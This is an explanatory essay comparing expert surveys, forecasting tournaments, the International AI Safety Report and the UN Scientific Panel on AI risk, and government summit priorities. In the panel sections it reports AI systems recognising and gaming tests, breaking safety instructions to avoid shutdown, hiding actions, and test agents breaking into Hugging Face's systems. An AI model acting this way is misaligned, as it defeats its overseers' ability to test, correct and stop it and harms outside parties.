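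Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The number fell to five when they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones was just below the 10% threshold, at 9%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, so one participant may have pictured a few safety tests and another a powerful new regulator.

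The chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes happening by 2030 depends partly on how closely the risks are linked. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, it would be 10%. The researchers didn't ask about this combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably linked, so the results don't show that a catastrophe is nearly certain.

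MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, says most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but the frameworks the researchers cite are American rules for dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, while the AI figures, as the researchers say, summarise beliefs.

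### Who should deal with the risks

Participants also scored seven groups from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Participants rated AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. They rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed industries.

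A single responsibility score covered an actor's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, so a government that could prevent a harm it didn't cause might score as high as the company that caused it. The result supports the idea that developers and governments should both act, but it can't settle who should pay. Saeri and colleagues also think the two sets of scores differ because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values.

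### Why 10% and 21% can't be compared

The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects a probability.

| | LEAP, wave 9 | MIT-led Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to rights, privacy or democracy |
| Latest date | 2100 | 2030 |
| Assumption | AI progress is slow or rapid | New protections are absent or pragmatic |
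| Risks | AI as a whole | 24 AI risks, each rated separately |
| Summary figure | Median | Mean |

The different thresholds alone make the figures incomparable. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed five million people, or a financial crash that killed nobody, would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far short of LEAP's threshold. The Delphi figures are also means, so a few very high answers would raise them.

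LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a slightly better comparison, because it has the same $100 billion threshold for damage and a much lower one for deaths. The LEAP experts' medians imply about a 16% chance of any such event by 2031. The Delphi participants put the chance from dangerous capabilities alone at about 21% by 2030. This suggests the Delphi participants were more worried, although some may have been thinking of gradual harm to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question doesn't cover.

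### The 2022 tournament

An earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, used the same threshold as the 2026 LEAP figures. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters make forecasts, argue about them in teams and revise them. According to a summary of the AI results by the researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

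Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing 10% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, giving it a 0.38% chance and nuclear weapons 0.074%. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks. When the organisers asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. They may have thought AI was the smaller danger but had received less money relative to its size.

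Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing people on this scale would be very hard, partly because millions live in remote places and people would defend themselves. The worried side listed biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap. When participants in a follow-up survey assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimated chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

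Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related test, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the question was phrased differently. The difference between 0.08% and 0.01% therefore deserves little weight.

### Forecasters mostly underestimated AI

Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, and 38 of its 172 have now been settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July. Across that question and three about tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and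 experts 24.6%.

The forecasters expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters were more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

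Newer forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panel member, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and included some of his own that were wrong.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
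| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had already argued in 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so his sample is not neutral. But the tournament's organisers picked their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and the results suggest a similar pattern.

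The forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### Does that mean they underestimate harm?

People who find AI dangerous often argue that forecasters who underestimated AI progress probably underestimate the risk of catastrophe too. This is partly right, and LEAP's conditional questions help show how much the estimates should change. If AI advances faster than people expected, the rapid scenario deserves more weight. If only the two scenarios are possible and a forecaster with the median views raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75%, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 should double, from 4% to 8%. It shouldn't rise above 10%, the estimate for the rapid scenario, because that figure already assumes very capable AI. A higher estimate would require a separate reason to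 think that capable AI is more dangerous than the panel believes.

There is little evidence on how well forecasters have predicted harm from AI, and some of it suggests that they overestimated it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but he expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than took place. He now thinks he was probably wrong that AI would change people's political views.

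One forecaster's misses can't establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect forecasts of harm from AI to be less reliable than forecasts of its capabilities. Capabilities have followed fairly steady trends, which a forecaster can extend. For a capability to cause a catastrophe, somebody has to misuse it or lose control of it, defences have to fail, and the damage has to spread before anyone stops it. Governments and companies can intervene at each stage, and forecasters have no trend line for how they will react. Forecasts of harm could be either too high or too low.

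Good short-term forecasters don't settle the question either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and beliefs about long-term risk. Since nobody could check the long-term forecasts, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting one another's. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had often discussed forecasts together.

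Forecasting records on other subjects help only a little in judging forecasts of AI catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million settled questions, events happened roughly as often as the combined forecasts implied. However, the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and they looked ahead by hours to years, while LEAP's questions about catastrophe look ahead by decades. LEAP's questions are also conditional, which means they ask what would happen if something else were true. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, nobody can ever score the forecasts for slow progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander says that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among the remaining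 challenges.

Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't tell us much about which forecaster was right. Suppose one gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by then, another gives 2%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 98%, so someone who began by trusting them equally should end up only 52% confident in the second.

### Who ends up on an expert panel

If we can't tell from the record whose estimates of catastrophe are right, the organisers' choice of whom to ask matters a lot. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Nobody knows how much this affected their results, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be.

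If 200 of 1,000 experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 20% and the other 800 put it at 1%, their average estimate is 4.8%. If half of the first group but only one in eight of the second answer a survey, each group supplies 100 respondents. The overall response rate is 20%, the same as among the people the researchers invited by email or nomination. The respondents' average is 10.5%, more than double the average for all 1,000, although everyone answered honestly. More rounds of discussion wouldn't correct this, because most of the people with lower estimates didn't respond.

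Real panels show signs of the same problem. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long regarded AI as a major threat to humanity. The tournament's 30 AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, without assuming anything about AI progress. Four years later, the larger LEAP panel gave 5% and 10%, assuming rapid progress. If experts had simply learned from events, the surprising progress in between should have raised the estimates. Most likely, the two panels contained different kinds of people, although the questions also differed somewhat.

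Choosing specialists for each risk has a less predictable effect. Saeri and colleagues say specialists may exaggerate the danger they study, but the specialists on overreliance and unsafe use ranked it only 20th of the 24 risks for severity. The same risk came 8th when members of the whole Delphi panel chose their top three concerns. The questions weren't identical, but in this case the specialists seem to have been less worried than the panel as a whole.

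Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy. That habit served them badly on AI progress but may still work for catastrophes, which are rare, so their low estimates in 2022 could reflect either good judgement or a habit that doesn't suit AI. Experts may err in the other direction. They know more about the technology, but many chose the field because they were already worried, and a survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of that earlier worry.

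## How do scientific panels judge AI, and how independent are they?

The *International AI Safety Report* and the 40-member UN Scientific Panel are the two international bodies that review the science of AI. They describe what research shows about each risk and leave governments to decide which risks matter most. Unlike surveys and forecasters, they do not rank AI among global risks or give it probabilities. Their choice of topics still affects what governments worry about, so it matters who makes that choice and whether anyone can influence it.

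### A report that governments requested but don't approve

The International AI Safety Report began when governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Yoshua Bengio, its chair, and together had full control of its content. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but it does not necessarily represent his own views.

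The writers first send early drafts to outside specialists, then a full draft to senior researchers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations. More than 100 experts contributed in all. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the advisory panel gives only technical feedback, so no government can remove text. But governments choose their own representatives on the panel. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The 32 nominating bodies that Bengio and colleagues name include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

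The report also has ties to a government and to the industry. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, one of Bengio's institutes. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can catch technical mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they have reasons to argue against findings that hurt their business. The range of views among the contributors is more reassuring. Sayash Kapoor belongs to the writing group and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, although both argue that AI is a normal technology. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

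The 2026 edition found that AI had kept improving, especially at mathematics, coding and working without supervision, but that its abilities remained uneven. A system that answers expert science questions may still miscount the objects in a picture. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow down, continue or accelerate sharply by 2030. The report also found that testing models before release had become less reliable because they more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such measures were still voluntary.

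### Forty experts and three months

An advisory body set up by the Secretary-General first recommended creating the UN Scientific Panel. According to Minkara, that body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that those discussions needed a factual basis. The General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The UN then considered more than 2,600 candidates, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation argued that the UN was overreaching.

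The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

The resolution limits the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the "non-military domain", so the panel's first report left out autonomous weapons and military uses of AI in chemistry and biology. This is a serious gap, because the argument that countries are racing one another is strongest for weapons. The omission doesn't show how dangerous the panel's members think military AI is.

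The panel also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, who co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence, according to IPS News.

The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report. They described their methods to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The whole panel chose seven themes, and members ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group with volunteers from each theme handled urgent editing. The panel met in person for three days in Madrid and held more than 60 meetings online.

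The report represents a "broad consensus", which means that members don't have to agree with every point. Before publication, each member could approve or refuse the whole text. The report would have recorded any refusal, but one member couldn't have blocked publication, and nobody refused. Ressa told the Assembly that governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree move towards the centre. The need to agree plausibly removes the most alarming claims, but it also removes the most hopeful ones, so a consensus text doesn't necessarily express less concern than its average author feels.

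### What the UN panel found about catastrophe and control

The *Preliminary Report* warns that AI's capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel describes two main ways this could happen. Novices could use AI to do harm that once required an expert, for example through biotechnology or cyberattacks, or people could lose control of AI agents that act with little supervision.

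On loss of control, the UN Scientific Panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some systems can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes good test results less reassuring. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also worries about AI that helps build better AI. In one set of tests, agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks lasting up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a minimum because AI has since improved.

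None of this gives the probability of a catastrophe. In the press release for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. People could agree with that whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three. The statement is a good reason to demand better safety evidence from developers, but it can't show whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons or pandemics.

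The panel acknowledges that it can't say how much AI raises the risk of a terrorist group starting a pandemic, or whether the time people save on individual tasks will make the economy richer. The economic forecasts it cites range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. The panel also lacks good data on AI's total environmental impact and its long-term effects on societies, as opposed to individual users.

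The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found little evidence of how well they work. For governments, this is the most awkward gap in the evidence, because the panel can tell them with some confidence that safeguards are lagging, but not which one to adopt next.

### Priorities without a ranking

At the June briefing, Poland asked which risks were most acute and underappreciated, and Latvia asked which needed the most immediate attention. Bengio didn't name one, but gave his personal opinion that governments' main blind spot is how far the technology could advance. He suggested that they prepare for several possible futures.

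Both bodies' choice of scope nevertheless shows some of their priorities. The first *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the second, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most advanced AI, partly because the evidence there is most uncertain and partly because the UN Scientific Panel would cover the wider field. They mostly left bias to the panel, so the narrower scope doesn't mean that bias had become less important.

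The space each risk gets in the reports is another clue to how the panels rank the risks. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the longest of the eight sections on particular risks is on loss of control, at about eight pages. Manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and threats to human autonomy get about seven each, while crime, unreliable systems and jobs get about five. The differences are small, and a confusing subject may take longer to explain. The UN's report covers loss of control in a chapter shared with cybersecurity and the environment. It gives whole chapters to human rights and democracy, and to culture and child safety.

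The wording shows how confident the writers are, not how much they think a risk matters. The UN panel states flatly that keeping increasingly capable agents under control is an unsolved problem, but it calls the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic "poorly understood". A pandemic could still be the worse of the two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such words fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while the UN panel's "may" could mean almost any probability.

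The UN panel can issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In July it said it planned briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The first two it published were on loss of control and on how countries can build their own ability to use AI.

An accident in the summer of 2026 prompted the first choice. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes three conditions for losing control: an AI with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity.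 The panel worries more that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This doesn't have to be permanent or kill anyone, so the term covers much more than an AI taking over the world. The panel doesn't predict a severe case, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. People stopped this incident, but the panel doubts they could count on doing so with more capable agents.

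The second brief, published in November, addresses a concern that developing countries raised at the June briefing. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network, countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can train people, share computers and collect data in their own languages. The brief also warns that users can get around an AI's safety protections more easily in some less common languages, so a model that passes its tests in English may be less safe in those languages.

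Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel said countries on this path can "sidestep many AI risks". This is true of some risks, such as depending on a foreign company that may withdraw its service, but much less true of the risks in the panel's first brief. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems did so without permission, and a country that builds only small models for farmers can still be attacked by someone else's large one.

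### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Both bodies say their main purpose is to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI changes within months, while researchers may need years to design a study, collect data and publish. Bengio told the General Assembly that the size of the stakes should guide governments. That is sound advice, but it leaves out how soon the harm might come.

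In an invented example, a government sees a 10% chance that some danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will do 100 units of damage. A rule that would prevent all of this damage costs 5 units. Never acting would lead to 10 units of damage on average, so the rule looks worthwhile. But the government could also wait a year for a study that will settle the question, and adopt the rule only if the danger is real.

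If a real danger has a 20% chance of doing its damage during that year, the average loss from waiting is 2.4, with 2 from the damage and 0.4 from the rule, so waiting is the best choice. If the chance is 70%, the average loss from waiting is about 7.2, and the government should act now. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 47%. Two ministers who agree about the danger and the stakes can therefore disagree about whether to act, because only one of them expects the damage to happen before the evidence is available.

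The example favors early action because it assumes that the rule works. If the rule had only a 40% chance of working, the expected loss from acting now would be 11 (5 for the rule and 6 in damage), which is worse than doing nothing. The UN panel's finding that hardly anyone has measured the effects of existing rules is therefore as important to this dilemma as its findings about the dangers. It also suggests that measuring those effects would be a cheap first step.

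### What the climate and biodiversity panels do differently

Governments gave themselves a bigger role in the science when they faced similar problems with the environment. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the arrangements in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) works much like the IPCC. Oweke explains that governments help to choose the questions for both panels, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

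| | Who sets the questions | Who approves the text | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, with experts | Governments approve the summary line by line | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Governments, with experts | Governments approve the summary | About three years |
| UN Scientific Panel | Its members, within the UN resolution | Its members, by broad consensus | One year, with briefs in between |
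| *International AI Safety Report* | Its writers, within the Bletchley mandate | Its writers, under the chair | One year |

A government that has approved a sentence about the climate can't easily dispute it in the next negotiation. But it can insist on weaker wording before approving it, and Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. No government has approved the AI reports, so their text can be blunter, but any government can ignore it.

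The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and approve the final text. The council could add dissenting footnotes, and could change the wording if two thirds of its members agreed to each change. This would have stopped a single country from blocking the report and might have made governments more committed to the findings, but it would also have let a large group of countries remove a finding they disliked. Since the United States voted against the panel's appointment, requiring every government's approval might have produced no report. For a first attempt, the UN was probably right to give governments no say in the text.

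An annual schedule is easier to defend than the biodiversity panel's slower one. The UN Scientific Panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer between annual reports. On the biodiversity panel's schedule, they would become at least 35 times longer, and a ministry would be reading about systems no longer in use.

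Some facts go out of date in less than a year. The July report gives the best score on the FrontierMath test as 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. By September, less than three months after the report came out, the best score was 94%, as Todd noted, so the share of unsolved problems had halved. The report is still useful because its findings about unequal access or weak testing don't expire when a score changes, but readers should treat its descriptions of what AI can't do as historical.

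Thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap, and the one on the Hugging Face incident appeared within months. But Oweke notes that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. A mistake in a hurried brief could do more damage than one in a long report, because politicians are more likely to read the brief.

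### Does the UN panel show that it is independent?

A week after the July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had claimed to be independent without proving it. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that outsiders had no way to check the panel's independence, but does not accuse the panel of serving anyone's interests. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. It also doesn't include declarations of members' interests, or explain how the panel chose its topics or where members disagreed.

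The co-chairs had answered some of this in June, when the European Union asked how they managed conflicts of interest. Ressa said that members keep their disclosures up to date, follow confidentiality rules and strictly limit who can enter meetings or see documents. The co-chairs also explained how members chose the themes and approved the text. In a September press release, the panel added that the UN does not review or approve its findings, which answers one of Tucker and colleagues' questions about political influence.

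These answers are limited because private disclosure lets panel members check one another but doesn't let the public check them. Tucker and colleagues are right about that, and publishing the declarations would take little effort. Their request goes further than the practice of the climate panel, the IPCC, which keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. The European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' forms in a public database, is the better model here because the companies that the AI panel assesses also employ or fund much of the field.

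Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. They can't outvote the other 36, and no member has a veto. But the panel did most of its drafting in seven working groups, which would have had about six members each if equal in size, and members asked for the groups they wanted. Four company employees in one group could have shaped its chapter substantially, even though everyone else on the panel could read the drafts. There is no sign that this happened. Excluding company researchers would be a mistake, because companies build almost all frontier models and their staff know things that academics don't. Requiring members to step aside when their employer's products are under discussion would solve most of the problem.

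Such a rule would have to come from the panel itself, because governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and passed a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decisions and reviews, and a smaller bureau applies them. At the UN Scientific Panel, the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both set the rules and apply them. This protects the panel from governments that might write rules to suit themselves, but it leaves the leadership with no outside check. Oweke thinks the decisions made before the first full report in 2027 will determine whether people trust the panel.

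The secretariat is another weak point. Oweke says governments did not want to give this work to the UN's technology office and preferred a group drawn from many UN agencies. The technology office coordinates the work anyway, with staff from several agencies. People who help with the drafting answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues still want a clear separation, because the office has its own policies to promote.

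### Complaints from both sides about emphasis

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophe first and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. India had raised a related concern in June, asking the panel to give as much attention to AI's benefits for developing countries as to its dangers.

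The report's contents only partly support the complaint. Of the eight headline findings in its chapter on the evidence, one is mainly about agents that act by themselves, while others cover neglected languages, unequal skills, false information and children's rights. The publicity was more one-sided. The first quotation in the July press release is Bengio's remark about catastrophic harm, and the first brief was about loss of control.

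But the link between the choice of topics and prominent members' interests seems real, and it extends beyond catastrophe. Ressa has spent years fighting online disinformation and told the General Assembly that the world was in an "information Armageddon". The threat to shared facts is one of the eight headline findings. Both subjects may well deserve their place, since an expert's main interest is often an important one. But without a published method for choosing topics, readers can't tell whether the panel included them because of the evidence or because of its members' interests.

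Other critics think the panel is too lenient with AI companies. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to its definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. He fears that governments will copy the definition into policies that hold nobody responsible. The panel partly addresses this elsewhere in its report (p. 38), where it says that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm from AI persuasion, and that private firms make many of the choices about safeguards and access. Salvaggio's concern still matters because lawmakers are more likely to copy the definition than that passage.

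Tucker and colleagues make a better case about the quality of the evidence. The panel warns that AI companies design most of their own safety tests, but its account of AI's hacking skills relies partly on Anthropic's publications about its own models. Sometimes the company is the only source because outsiders don't have access to the system. In those cases the panel could at least mark which claims come from a company with a commercial interest.

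The critics also have connections to disclose. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article has received money from Omidyar, one of the panel's donors. Notes under the article disclose both connections, and the critics are asking the panel for roughly the same kind of disclosure.

### Two reports with the same chair

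Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel also work on the *International AI Safety Report*, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are senior advisers. The UN's July report cites the *International AI Safety Report* at least six times, including as a source for the evidence dilemma. Both reports warn governments that safety tests are becoming unreliable, but the warnings come partly from the same people describing the same studies.

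There are good reasons to have both bodies. The *International AI Safety Report* can examine the dangers of the most advanced systems in depth, while the UN panel looks at schools, farms, languages and rights, and has members from many countries that rarely take part in such work. The *International AI Safety Report* depends on the continued interest of the governments behind it, whereas the UN panel has a standing mandate. If one lost its funding or came under political pressure, the other could carry on.

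Sharing a chair makes it easier for the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* to divide the work, but it weakens the case for treating them as separate checks on each other. Bengio has strong public views about the danger of losing control of AI. He can't impose them, since he has a co-chair at the UN and no veto, and the report's writing team includes people who disagree with him. But a chair influences which questions come up, who speaks to the press and which findings go at the top. Agreement between the two bodies would be more convincing if the next leader of either came from outside Bengio's circle.

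## What do governments put first in international AI talks?

Scientific panels leave governments to decide which AI risks matter most. Governments seldom publish a ranking, but their priorities show in the names and agendas of their summits and in what they are willing to sign. In November 2023 they met at Bletchley to discuss the safety of frontier AI. In a UN consultation before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, governments said their top priority was capacity-building, which means getting the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most of the other groups that responded put safety first.

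### From the Safety Summit to the Impact Summit

The British government called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. It wanted "targeted international action which promotes safety at the frontier of AI", according to its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*. But the talks covered more than catastrophes. City AM's article *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, published the week of the summit, pointed out that the declaration also recognised risks in daily life.

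| Meeting | Official name | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
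| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US and China |

Governments and companies made their most specific promises about frontier AI at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety plans and say at what point a risk would be too severe to accept, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on such thresholds. But the leaders' declaration already put innovation and inclusion next to safety. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Britain partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

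The summits' guest lists changed along with their agendas, so the new agendas don't necessarily mean that governments stopped worrying about frontier AI. A meeting of 80 countries will probably spend more time on access to AI than a meeting of 28, because most of the extra countries don't build frontier systems. The United States changed its position most clearly, signing at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden and then taking a different approach under President Trump. Some safety work continued outside the summits, in government testing institutes and the *International AI Safety Report*.

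The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a useful comparison because its membership didn't change. Its leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies to a working lunch with the leaders. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The one on protecting children online covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. The leaders' other AI discussions were mainly about secure supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for getting developers of advanced AI to report on how they manage risks, although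 officials had updated it in May.

The most concrete commitments concerned children, not frontier systems. Child protection was probably easier to agree on because no government defends harming children, and the remedies don't require anyone to slow a frontier AI programme. The number of developing countries present can't explain the focus on children, because they attended only as guests.

### Who wrote the Geneva agenda?

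UN agendas usually start with a mandate that every state can accept. The chairs then turn it into sessions, and outsiders comment. Governments chose the Global Dialogue's subjects almost a year before it met, in a resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in August 2025. The resolution listed seven subjects, (a) to (g), which the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, grouped into four clusters. The UN website shows which cluster each subject is in.

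| Cluster | Subjects from the resolution |
|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities and implications | (c) social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| 2. Bridging AI divides | (b) capacity gaps; (g) open-source software, open data and open models |
| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | (a) safe, secure and trustworthy systems; (d) compatible approaches to governance |
| 4. Human rights | (e) human rights; (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight |

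Safety was the first topic in the resolution but the third in the clusters. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists the sessions on opportunities and capacity for the first afternoon and those on safety and human rights for the next morning. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Aneja and Gupta think this order reflects an assumption at the UN that more access to AI is always good.

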